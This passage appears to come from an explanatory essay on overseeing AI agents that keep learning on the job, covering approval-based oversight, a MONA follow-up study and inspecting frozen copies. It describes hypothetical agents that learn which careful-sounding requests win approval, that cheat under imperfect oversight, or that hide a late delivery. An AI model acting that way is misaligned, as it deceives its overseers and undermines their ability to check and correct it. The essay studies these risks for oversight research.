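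He gives the example of an agent that asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the agent is. The agent may already know the answer and have learned that careful-sounding requests win approval. An agent that really needs the document would give the same explanation.

Approval from an imperfect overseer can also leave an agent unable to do its job. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated MONA's block-pushing test with an overseer that had learned what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under a perfect overseer. The paper attributes the low rate to too little optimization, and the runs were small, so better training might close much of the gap.

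Pausing the agent's learning would give developers a fixed version to inspect. They could put a frozen copy through a hundred versions of a situation where it could hide a late delivery, restoring it after each one so that it didn't remember earlier tests. If the agent stopped for a week of inspection after every four weeks of work, the project would take 25 per cent longer. If it kept working and learning while developers inspected a copy, the version they approved would be a week out of date.

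A stricter rule would let the agent work only with weights that had passed inspection, so it could learn nothing lasting between inspections. Such an agent might handle routine orders well but struggle with a negotiation in which each meeting depended on the last. Developers could shorten these gaps by inspecting every few days, but each inspection would then be shorter and find less. If an inspection revealed a problem, they could restore the last approved version, but the contracts the agent had signed since then would still bind the company.
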